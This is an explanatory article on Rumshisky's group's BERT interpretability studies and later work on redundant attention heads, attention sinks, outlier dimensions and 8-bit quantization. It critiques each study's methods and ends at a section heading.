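# How Anna Rumshisky's studies of BERT influenced later interpretability research

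## What the two BERT papers measured and claimed

Anna Rumshisky is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell whose research group published some of the first detailed studies of how BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, works internally. BERT and its relatives soon led the standard rankings for tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis, but little was known about why. Researchers began to study how the model worked, and the field became known as BERTology. Rumshisky co-wrote two papers in this field. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) reported experiments on the model's attention mechanism, and *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed what the field had learned. Some later research on attention, compression and the reverse-engineering of neural networks builds on these papers,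 and some reached similar results separately.

### How BERT processes text

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, each vector has 768 numbers. The starting vector combines the token's identity, its position and the text segment it belongs to. The vector then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, followed by a fully connected network that works on each token separately. BERT-base therefore has 144 heads in total.

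Each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Stacked up for the whole text, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the head's output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a key vector (64 in BERT-base). For a single token i, the calculation runs as follows. The head takes the dot product of token i's query with the key of every token j and divides by √d, which keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The output for token i is the weighted average of the value vectors, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Because BERT reads in both directions, j can stand before or after i.

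For a text of L tokens, a head's attention weights form an L × L grid called an attention map. Most of the 2019 experiments use these maps. A map leaves out the value vectors, so it shows how a head distributes its weight but not how much information moves between tokens as a result.

BERT's input also contains special tokens. [CLS] comes at the start, and the model's final vector for it is usually the classifier's input. [SEP] marks the end of a sentence or the boundary between two. In pre-training, BERT first learns to predict hidden words in ordinary text and whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, engineers then add one or more output layers and continue training on labelled examples of a single task.

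Kovaleva and colleagues used seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding. The model judges whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing, how similar two sentences are (STS-B), and whether a piece of a film review is positive (SST-2). It also judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and MNLI) and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI).

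Researchers in this area repeatedly use probing classifiers and ablation. A probing classifier is a small model trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from another model's internal vectors. Ablation means disabling part of a model to see how its behaviour changes.

### Authorship

Olga Kovaleva is the first author of the 2019 paper, followed by Alexey Romanov, Anna Rogers and Rumshisky, all then at UMass Lowell. Rogers is the first author of the survey, followed by Kovaleva and Rumshisky. A US National Science Foundation award to Rumshisky partly funded both papers. Neither paper lists what each author contributed, so calling a result "Rumshisky's finding" would claim more than anyone outside the group can know. UMass Lowell's page *Anna Rumshisky* lists her as an associate professor and director of the university's Center for AI Computing Research.

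In their conclusion, Kovaleva and colleagues say their "most surprising finding" is that BERT can perform better with some of its attention disabled, and they recommend pruning as the next direction for research. Rumshisky is one of the paper's four authors, and the passage does not distinguish her opinion from those of her co-authors.

### Five attention patterns

The 2019 study began with inspection by eye. The authors ran GLUE examples through pre-trained and fine-tuned models, looked at the attention maps and found the same few shapes in head after head. They sorted them into five classes:

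- **Vertical:** tokens all over the text put their weight on the same one or two tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP], which draws a vertical stripe.
- **Diagonal:** each token attends to the one before or after it.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mixture of these two.
- **Block:** in tasks with two sentences, tokens attend within their own sentence.
- **Heterogeneous:** the map varies with the input and has no distinct structure.

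The authors note that their classes agree with an earlier blog post that described six patterns in BERT.

They expected to find linguistic information in the heterogeneous maps, because they thought the diagonals came from pre-training on word prediction and the stripes mostly tracked special tokens. To estimate how common each class was, they labelled around 400 maps by hand and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model common in image recognition, to do the same. The network had eight convolutional layers and reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. (F1 combines precision and recall; a perfect classifier scores 1.) They then applied it to maps from up to 1,000 validation examples per task. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP.

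Kovaleva and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, since a map with no simple shape need not encode anything about language. The bound is only approximate, because the classifier mislabels some maps and the percentages include its errors. Another experiment in the same paper reveals a problem with the diagonal class. The team searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects and nouns to pronouns, and the candidates they found had diagonal maps. In English a verb often stands right beside its subject, so a head that tracks subjects and a head that tracks the neighbouring word can produce the same map. The team therefore limits the bound to structure "beyond adjacency and separator tokens" and suggests repeating the work on languages with free word order or with the verb at the end.

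*A Primer in BERTology*, a survey published a year later, reports the result less carefully. It says the 2019 study showed that most heads do not directly encode any non-trivial linguistic information, because "less than 50%" of them exhibit the heterogeneous pattern. That does not match the original range, which reaches 61% on QQP. The survey's figure may be an average over tasks, but the survey doesn't say so. Its conclusion is also stronger than that of the 2019 paper, which estimated how many heads *could* carry such information. An upper bound of 61% is compatible with most heads carrying it. It is more accurate to cite the range of 32% to 61% and name the tasks.

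### The search for heads that track meaning

A second experiment tested whether any single head captures a known semantic relation. It used FrameNet, a database in which annotators have marked the participants in the situation that a word evokes. "Sell", for instance, evokes a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. A head that captured such relations should put high weight on the link between the evoking word and a participant.

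The researchers filtered the sentences mainly to rule out simpler explanations for the results. They kept only participants of three tokens or fewer and dropped sentences longer than 12 tokens, because longer sentences are more likely to contain other, unmarked frames. They also excluded sentences in which the linked items were less than two tokens apart, so that a head could not score well just by attending to neighbouring tokens. This left 473 sentences. For each of the 144 heads in pre-trained BERT, they took the highest attention weight on the annotated link in each sentence and averaged these weights across sentences.

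Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both put high weight on "he" while processing "agitated". Kovaleva and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that some heads specialize in such relations.

That wording is about right, though it may be generous. The paper supports the result by noting that both averages exceed the 99th percentile of values for all heads. If those values are the 144 averaged scores, the two highest heads would exceed that threshold whatever the data looked like. The paper does not compare these links with unrelated word pairs at the same distance, which would be more informative. Its ablation further weakens the case for the two heads' practical importance, since disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks.

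### Before and after fine-tuning

The third question was how fine-tuning changes attention. For each head, the researchers flattened the pre-trained and fine-tuned attention maps into vectors and computed their cosine similarity, averaged over up to 1,000 development examples per task. Attention in the last two layers changed most on every task except QQP.

They compared this with the models' scores, including those of a BERT fine-tuned from random weights, without pre-training. The table gives accuracy on the validation data.

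| Task | Dataset size | Pre-trained, not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned from random weights | Fine-tuned from pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 5,800 | 31.6 | 68.3 | 82.3 |
| STS-B | 8,600 | 33.1 | 2.9 | 82.7 |
| SST-2 | 70,000 | 49.1 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| QQP | 400,000 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 2,700 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 64.6 |
| QNLI | 130,000 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| MNLI | 440,000 | 31.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 |

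Fine-tuning raised the pre-trained model's accuracy by 35.9 points on average. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the last two layers encode the task-specific features responsible for this gain, and that earlier layers hold more basic information.

The scores alone don't establish that conclusion. Without fine-tuning, the model scored close to 50% on SST-2, RTE and QNLI, about what guessing would give on tasks with two possible answers. Much of the 35.9-point difference is therefore between guessing and having learned the task. A large change in a layer's attention also doesn't prove that the change caused the improvement. *A Primer in BERTology* cites better evidence from another group, Hao and colleagues, who restored the lower layers of a fine-tuned BERT to their original weights and found no dramatic loss in performance. Together, the two results make a reasonable case that most of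 the improvement from fine-tuning comes from changes to layers near the top of the model.

The last two columns are the better test of pre-training. The model that started from pre-trained weights scored higher on all seven tasks, by 11.5 to almost 80 points. The paper presents this as a sign that pre-training supplies useful linguistic knowledge. Pre-training certainly supplies something useful, but the scores don't establish whether it is knowledge of language in a linguist's sense.

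### The survey and its research agenda

In *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article in The Gradient, Rogers described how quickly the survey grew. The first version, in February 2020, covered about 40 papers. By June there were more than a hundred to cover. The final version cites about 150 works on BERT. The authors stopped there partly because they ran out of journal pages in August. In the abstract, they describe it as the first survey of over 150 studies of the model.

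*A Primer in BERTology* first reviews mixed evidence about what BERT knows about language and the world. Researchers had recovered syntactic structure from BERT's token vectors, but Ettinger found that the model's predictions did not change when she shuffled the words of a sentence or removed its subjects and objects. The survey suggests that BERT is more likely to have syntactic knowledge it does not need for its tasks than to lack that knowledge. BERT could also fill in blanks in statements about the world well enough to compete with methods built on knowledge bases for some types of relation, but it reasoned poorly from the facts it had stored. For example, it could report that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but it did not infer that a house is bigger than a person.

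The survey reports that information about word order is strongest in BERT's lower layers and syntactic information in the middle ones, while the final layers are the most specific to the task. The evidence on semantics was less clear, and one influential study found semantic information spread across the whole model.

The remaining chapters are more practical. One reviews changes to training, such as dropping the next-sentence task. Several groups had found that this did no harm or helped slightly. Another chapter covers overparameterization, which means that a model has more parameters than it uses well, and the methods for shrinking BERT that exploit this. One compressed version, MobileBERT, matched BERT-base on the reported tests at less than a quarter of its size.

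"A Primer in BERTology" closes with four proposals for research. The first is to create benchmarks that require verbal reasoning, because BERT had scored well on existing ones by exploiting shallow shortcuts in the data. The second is to develop tests that cover the full range of linguistic competence and measure a model's sensitivity as well as its errors. The third is to develop methods for teaching models to reason with the facts they have already learned. The fourth is to find out which knowledge a model uses when it makes a prediction, since most studies, including those built on probing classifiers, had examined only what knowledge it contains.

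### Citations and influence

Citation counts do not show how much either paper influenced later research. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020), for example, cites the 2019 study in the same bracket as papers by Voita and colleagues and by Clark and colleagues, as examples of work that visualizes attention weights. Each of the three gains a citation, but a reader cannot tell which of them, if any, influenced the new work. A researcher who cites the survey may be using a result from any of the 150 studies it covers, in which case the credit belongs to that study. Researchers also cite their own work. The survey refers to the 2019 paper about a dozen times, and the two share three authors.

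A later paper shows *documented influence* if it cites the earlier work and states what it used. The follow-up by Sai Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, which Rogers describes in The Gradient, does both. They trained a new classifier on the same 400 hand-labelled attention maps and used the same five classes to examine which heads survive pruning. Rogers and Rumshisky also co-wrote the original paper, so this is weak evidence of influence outside their group. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues continued this line of work but turned from attention to a handful of unusually large values in BERT's layer outputs.

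A *parallel finding* is a similar result that another group reached separately, whether or not it cites the earlier work. The most important one here is in *What Does BERT Look At?*, which Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues posted in June 2019. They ran 1,000 random Wikipedia segments through the pre-trained BERT-base model and found that heads often give more than half of their attention to [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas. The UMass Lowell study, which followed in August and does not cite the June paper, mostly examined models fine-tuned on GLUE. The UMass Lowell group called its study the "first detailed analysis" of the linguistic information in BERT's attention weights, but that claim is hard to accept without qualification given the June paper. Both groups deserve credit for discovering that BERT's heads give so much attention to special tokens, though Clark and colleagues reported it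 first.

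## Redundant attention heads and attention to special tokens

Kovaleva and colleagues recommended pruning BERT because some scores rose when they disabled attention heads. Two other groups had already removed heads from similar models with little harm. Their 2019 study also found that many heads put most of their weight on tokens with almost no meaning, but it did not explain why. In 2023, researchers found the same behaviour in much larger language models and named it the attention sink.

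### The head-disabling test

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by setting each of its attention weights to 1/L for an input of L tokens. The head then outputs the same average of the value vectors, (1/L)Σⱼvⱼ, for every token. This removes only the head's learned attention pattern, so the head still contributes to the model. If the score doesn't drop, the model can do without that pattern, but it may still need the head's averaged output.

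They disabled single heads and then whole layers of 12 heads. On every task, disabling some heads lowered the score and disabling others raised it. The largest gain from disabling one head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points but lowered the QNLI and MNLI scores by up to 0.2.

These gains amount to very few examples. The paper does not give the sizes of its validation sets, but its scores are consistent with the standard GLUE sets, which have 408 sentence pairs for MRPC and 277 for RTE. At those sizes, the RTE gain is nine pairs. The MRPC gain of 1.2 points is five pairs if it refers to accuracy, but the paper does not make clear whether it is accuracy or F1.

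The group also picked the best of 144 heads on the same examples it used to measure the gain. Suppose that disabling a head changes the model's answer on ten MRPC pairs, and that each change is equally likely to help or hurt. Disabling a head would then produce a net gain of six or more correct answers by chance for about 5% of heads, or about eight of the 144. So a best gain of five pairs is no evidence that any particular head does harm. The RTE result is harder to dismiss because it comes from a choice among only 12 layers, but the paper reports no repeat runs with other random seeds.

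On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score on average. This result avoids the selection problem because it averages over heads instead of singling out those whose removal helped most. It could still be specific to one fine-tuned model on one small set of examples.

The full fine-tuned model was also a weak starting point, scoring 78.6 on MNLI. In the group's 2020 follow-up, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky reached about 80 on that task by retraining a cut-down BERT made mainly of the parts their pruning method had rejected. A crude change can more easily improve a poorly fine-tuned model.

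The experiment does support the milder claim that BERT can lose any one of many learned attention patterns with little drop in performance on these tasks. But the models for STS-B and RTE both relied on the same two heads, which put high weight on words that occur in both sentences. Matching words across the pair is a sensible shortcut for judging similarity or entailment.

### Earlier pruning studies

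Three months before the UMass Lowell paper, Michel, Levy and Neubig tested a stricter form of removal in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). They replaced a head's output with zeros, so nothing from it reached the rest of the model. In the encoder of an English–French translation model, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in four of those cases the translations improved. At their threshold of p < 0.01, chance alone would produce about one significant result among 96 heads.

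They also cut whole layers down to a single head. To avoid the selection problem, they repeated this test with one set of examples for choosing the head and another for measuring the result. In BERT, this caused no significant loss at any layer. In the translation model, cutting the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder down to one head lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points from a base of about 36.

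A head can look dispensable on its own because another head does the same job, so Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively. They ranked each head h by an importance score,

I_h = E |Att_h(x)ᵀ ∂ℒ/∂Att_h(x)|

where Att_h(x) is the head's output on input x, ℒ is the model's loss and E is the average over inputs. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank. Removing the lowest-ranked heads first, they could prune about 40% of BERT's heads with no noticeable damage on MNLI, after which accuracy fell sharply. Most heads were dispensable singly, but the model still needed the majority of them.

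In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also posted in May 2019, Voita, Talbot and colleagues pruned much further because they let the model adapt. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates, which pushed most of them to zero. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from their English–Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads to be pruned tended to have recognizable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

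Kovaleva and colleagues at UMass Lowell cite both Michel's and Voita's papers and describe Michel's result as in line with their own. Michel's and Voita's groups therefore deserve first credit for showing that transformers have redundant heads. Kovaleva's paper extended the evidence to seven GLUE tasks and added an observation about the cause, that many heads repeat the same few patterns.

### Which heads survive

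If pruning keeps the attention heads a model needs for a task, those heads should show how the model solves it. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky tested this idea on nine GLUE tasks. They extended Michel's importance score to BERT's fully connected networks, then pruned heads and networks for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. They ran this five times per task, each with a different random initialization of the output layer.

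The heads that survived pruning varied across the five runs, with agreement of only 0.15 to 0.32 by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). At any given step most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the method could have removed almost any of them. After retraining, randomly chosen subnetworks of the same size mostly did as well as the selected ones. Even the rejected parts averaged 0.67 across the tasks once retrained, against 0.52 for a randomly pruned BERT without pre-training, so they seem to have been redundant more because they were interchangeable with other parts than because they were useless.

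Heads that survived pruning in all five runs were not especially likely to have heterogeneous attention maps, the kind that might carry linguistic information (the correlation was 0.015). This conflicts with Voita's account, in which specialized heads outlast the rest. But the two studies used different models, tasks and pruning methods, and *A Primer in BERTology* calls the evidence inconclusive. Prasanna and colleagues also selected and scored their subnetworks on the same validation data, so the exact scores of the selected ones are probably too high. This reuse of data less easily explains the instability across runs.

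Recent theory suggests why models have surplus heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model in which H heads must find F hidden features. With modified versions of softmax, removing about H − F heads does little harm, which leaves roughly one head per feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that spreading a fixed capacity over several heads reduces interference between the relations they track, until each head becomes too small. It credits Michel and Voita for the finding that many heads can be pruned. Both results concern simplified tasks, and neither establishes how many heads a current large language model could lose. The 40% figure comes from BERT-base on one task, and applying it to models thousands of times larger would be a guess.

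### Attention to special tokens

Kovaleva and colleagues found that the vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps came almost entirely from two special tokens, with [CLS] prominent in earlier layers and [SEP] in later ones. They had first suspected that the stripes marked words that mattered for the task. To check, they added up the attention weight that nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and the special tokens each received from the whole input, then divided by the input's length. Fine-tuning raised attention to negation words on QNLI and to nouns and direct objects on three other tasks, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens.

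Clark and colleagues had already proposed an explanation in *What Does BERT Look At?*. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Over 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to itself and the other [SEP]. This counts against the idea that [SEP] collects information about its segment for other heads to read, because it should then attend broadly across the segment.

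Clark and colleagues suggested that [SEP] serves as a no-op, which a head attends to when its function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words that were not nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. They also estimated from gradients that, from layer 5 on, changing the amount of attention to [SEP] would have very little effect on BERT's predictions.

This account was incomplete, because a large weight on a token should pull that token's information into the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, supplied the missing step. A token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its transformed value vector, so a short vector can cancel a large weight. Consider a head with three tokens to choose from and value vectors of just two numbers:

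| Token | Weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.95 | (0.1, 0) | (0.095, 0) |
| dog | 0.03 | (4, 0) | (0.12, 0) |
| barked | 0.02 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.10) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, (0.215, 0.10), which has length 0.24. "Dog" contributes more than [SEP] even though its attention weight is less than a thirtieth as large, and the head as a whole adds very little.

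The example also shows how the two ways of disabling a head differ. Michel's method sets this output to zero, which changes almost nothing. The UMass Lowell method gives each token a weight of 1/3 and produces (1.37, 1.67), which is about nine times as long as the original vector. When a head attends mostly to [SEP] and contributes almost nothing, replacing its weights with 1/L makes it contribute more. The 2019 test was therefore a poor way to find out whether such heads are dispensable.

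The cancellation occurs in BERT, but it is less extreme. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through BERT-base and found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The [SEP] vectors were short but not zero. In the two heads for which the paper lists a range, the minimum lengths for any token were 0.96 and 1.35.

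However, when Prasanna and colleagues repeated their analysis taking vector lengths into account, they found that on three tasks the heads that survived every run still relied heavily on the vertical pattern. Some attention to special tokens in fine-tuned models may therefore carry information. Attention to these tokens also depends on the input. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very low attention to both [CLS] and [SEP] when BERT processes source code.

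### Attention sinks in large language models

Chatbots rely on models that generate one token at a time and attend only to earlier tokens. The model stores the keys and values of those tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the conversation. Keeping only the most recent tokens would limit its size, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that the model's performance collapses as soon as the first few tokens are removed from the store.

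The tests measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, Llama-2-13B scored 5,158. With the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, it scored 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. The effect was smaller in another test, where Falcon-7B's perplexity fell only from 17.90 to 12.12.

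Their explanation is close to Clark's. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no good match still has to put its weight somewhere. The first tokens are a convenient place because every later token can attend to them. In all but the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B, a token 4,096 places into the text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token.

The three-token example shows why deleting a nearly empty token does so much damage. Without [SEP], softmax rescales the other two weights from 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.6 and 0.4. The output becomes (2.4, 2.0), about 13 times as long as before. This happens in many heads at once, so heads that were adding almost nothing now add a great deal.

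Xiao and colleagues built on this finding with StreamingLLM, a method that permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside the most recent ones. It let several models process four million tokens stably, up to 22.2 times faster per token than recomputing the recent window each time. It does not lengthen a model's memory, and accuracy fell to zero when the answer to a question lay outside the stored tokens.

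### Competing explanations

Some researchers call a head dormant when it sends nearly all its weight to a sink and contributes almost nothing on a given input. A dormant head is not necessarily redundant. Clark's verb–object head is inactive on most words and active only on the few it applies to, so it could look useless on a test set with few such words.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, argue that no-op is only half the story. In their account, a sink can also broadcast: its value vector has a normal length, and the head adds that same vector to many tokens at once. This resembles the explanation that Clark and colleagues considered for [SEP] and rejected. The attention maps look alike in both cases, but the value vectors differ. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on one token and its output is no longer than δ, that token's value vector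 v must satisfy

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. In the three-token example, ε is 0.05, δ is 0.24 and V is 5, so the sink's vector can be no longer than about 0.51. Its actual length is 0.1.

The team found both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. Setting the value vector of a no-op sink to zero barely changed the model's final representations, but removing a broadcast sink's contribution did change them. These experiments are good evidence that two different mechanisms can produce the same attention pattern, but they do not show how common each mechanism is in language models.

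Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 hold that sinks substitute for a missing bias term, limit excessive mixing of information between tokens, or serve as fixed reference points in the model's internal space. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews these alongside work that traces sinks to extremely large internal values, and concludes that no framework yet unites them. Several could be true together, since sinks are useful because they let a head do nothing, while the large values describe how the model creates them.

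### Fixes in current models

If heads need a way to do nothing, engineers can provide one directly. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input, so the head can close its gate without needing a sink. A learned sink term adds an extra quantity to the denominator of the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₖ exp(xᵢₖ))

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of token j for token i, and s is a number the model learns. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. In the three-token example, the extra term could take the 95% and leave "dog" and "barked" with their small weights.

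When Xiao and colleagues fixed s at 0 in a model with 160 million parameters, the model still relied on the first tokens. Adding a learned placeholder token to the start of every training example worked better. With that token in the store, perplexity was 18.01, compared with 18.49 for an ordinary model that kept one initial token.

Developers have since used such fixes in large models. According to Su and colleagues, some of whom work on Meituan's LongCat models, Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use learned bias terms, and LongCat-Flash discourages sinks with an extra penalty during training. Most of these methods require training a model from scratch, and gates add some delay. Gates may also replace one kind of sink with another. In Fesser's vision models, they eliminated no-op sinks but increased broadcast sinks.

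### The line from BERT to attention sinks

Kobayashi's paper was influenced by both Clark and Kovaleva, whom it cites for the finding that special tokens receive large weights. It then shows why those weights mislead. The paper draws more on Clark and colleagues, reusing their data and testing their no-op hypothesis.

StreamingLLM is a parallel finding. Its reference list includes neither of the 2019 attention studies nor *A Primer in BERTology*. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues support their hypothesis by reporting that BERT concentrates attention on [SEP] in most layers, which both groups had published four years earlier. They credit 2023 work on quantization by Bondarenko and colleagues with a similar idea, so any influence from the BERT studies would have to be indirect.

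Su and colleagues trace attention sinks back to BERT. Their table of surveyed work lists only one 2019 paper under "classical language models", the one by Clark and colleagues, and they reproduce a figure from it. The UMass Lowell study is not listed there, though the survey may cite it elsewhere. Giving Clark and colleagues the main credit is fair because they came first and proposed the explanation that later work developed. The UMass Lowell group showed that the pattern persists after fine-tuning and that hardly any of it reflects attention to meaningful words.

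## Outlier dimensions and the quantization of large models

Michel and colleagues could prune about 40% of BERT's attention heads with little loss of accuracy on MNLI. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues set 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero, and accuracy on the same task fell by 27.9 points. All 48 belong to two of the 768 positions in BERT's token vectors, which they call outlier dimensions. Engineers found similar outliers when they tried to run models at lower numerical precision.

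### The 48 parameters

Each BERT layer ends with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which brings every token's vector to a standard scale. For a vector x of m numbers, it computes

μ = (1/m) Σⱼ xⱼ

σ² = (1/m) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)²

yⱼ = γⱼ(xⱼ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + βⱼ

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns a scaling factor γⱼ and a bias βⱼ for each dimension and applies the same pair to every token.

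Kovaleva and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if its scaling factor and its bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. Dimensions 308 and 381 meet this rule in BERT-base. They had to relax the rule to a third of the layers for BERT-large, and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training. They then set both parameters of the outlier dimensions to zero in every layer and measured the loss on hidden-word prediction, where lower is better. The random figures are averages over 1,000 draws of the same number of ordinary dimensions.

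| Model | Parameters zeroed | Full model | Random dimensions zeroed | Outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Zeroing 48 parameters is a larger intervention than it sounds. When γⱼ and βⱼ are both zero, yⱼ is zero for every token, so the experiment deletes two whole coordinates from every vector at the end of every layer. The random control still shows that these coordinates are special. Zeroing the 24 largest biases in BERT-base wherever they occurred, along with their scaling factors, raised the loss only to 3.42, so the position of the parameters matters as well as their size.

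Removing both outliers from the fine-tuned models cut the STS-B score for sentence similarity from 88.8 to 44.7, but the MRPC paraphrase score fell by only 8.6 points. When the group removed the outliers before fine-tuning, the models mostly recovered, with an average loss of about 1.5 points according to the paper's table (its text gives 1.1). So the rest of the trained network probably depends on the outliers' values but can adjust to their absence during fine-tuning, and the outliers probably do not hold knowledge that BERT cannot replace.

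GPT-2 seemed more robust. Disabling one dimension raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, which the group attributed to the model's larger size. But size offered limited protection, since disabling six dimensions raised its perplexity more than 300-fold.

### Parallel findings

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found outliers by inspecting token vectors. They posted their paper in November 2020, six months before Kovaleva and colleagues posted *BERT Busters*, and each group describes the other's work as concurrent. Both groups found outliers in dimensions 77 and 588 of RoBERTa. In BERT-base, Luo and colleagues found an outlier in dimension 557, which doesn't match Kovaleva and colleagues' results. The two groups may have used different copies of the model, since Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that copies of BERT-base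 from different sources have outliers in different dimensions.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether outliers matter, but they intervened at different points. Luo and colleagues zeroed the outliers in BERT's finished vectors, then trained a new classifier on the edited vectors for film reviews and compared them by cosine similarity for STS-B. Accuracy on the reviews fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%, and the STS-B score rose from 58.6 to 63.1. Kovaleva and colleagues edited every layer of a trained model, so each layer passed on vectors unlike those in training.

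Cosine similarity also explains why the STS-B score rose. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of about 0.99, but removing the first coordinate reduces it to zero. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found an extreme case in two layers of the language model XLNet, where one dimension accounted for over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. Deleting such "rogue dimensions" from the final layer of XLNet or GPT-2 hardly changed the models' predictions. That fits *BERT Busters*, where disabling outliers in only the last layer did little harm.

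As a remedy, they standardized each dimension before comparing vectors. The final layers then matched human judgments of word similarity about as well as the middle layers did. Some earlier evidence that BERT's last layers lose general information about words may therefore reflect the measuring method.

### Position or frequency

Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to position embeddings, the vectors that encode a token's position. They pre-trained RoBERTa with and without these embeddings, and only the version with them developed outliers. But the version without them learned far less, with a perplexity of 354.0 against 4.3, so it could have lacked outliers for other reasons.

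Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that outliers reflect how often tokens occur. They first repeated the *BERT Busters* test over five fine-tuning runs. Average MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, which confirms the effect, though not independently, since Rogers worked on both papers. They then found that values in the outlier dimensions correlated with a token's frequency in the pre-training data, most strongly in the early or middle layers.

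To test for a causal link, they pre-trained three versions of BERT-medium:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | After removing the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many [SEP] tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The last row supports the frequency account, though Puccetti and colleagues concede that the outlier may matter less partly because the model is worse overall. The frequency of [SEP] alone can't easily explain the middle row, where making [SEP] rarer more than doubled the damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model depended more on its outlier because it had only one. Position may still play a part, since BERT's two outliers did most of their damage in different layers and so may have different origins.

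### Why outliers spoil 8-bit arithmetic

Quantization saves memory by storing or computing numbers at lower precision. A common 8-bit method multiplies a block of numbers by 127 divided by the largest absolute value in it, then rounds to whole numbers. For the block [0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 60], the multiplier is 127/60, or about 2.12, and the result is [0, −1, 1, 127]. Dividing by 2.12 to undo the scaling gives roughly [0, −0.47, 0.47, 60]. The first three numbers now sum to zero instead of 0.3.

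Without the 60, the multiplier would be 254 and the integers would be [25, −76, 127], which sum to 0.299 when converted back. The 60 takes up nearly the whole integer range. Capping it at 0.5 would keep the small numbers accurate but lose a large value that the model may depend on.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) found this problem in BERT-base, as they describe in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*. Converting the whole model to 8 bits cut its average GLUE score from 83.06 to 71.03. Converting only the stored weights did not lower the score, so the drop came from the activations, the values a model computes as it runs. The output of the fully connected networks, where a few dimensions held outliers, caused the largest drop. Sorting the dimensions by range, dividing them into six groups and giving each group its own multiplier brought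 the score back up to 82.45.

### LLM.int8()

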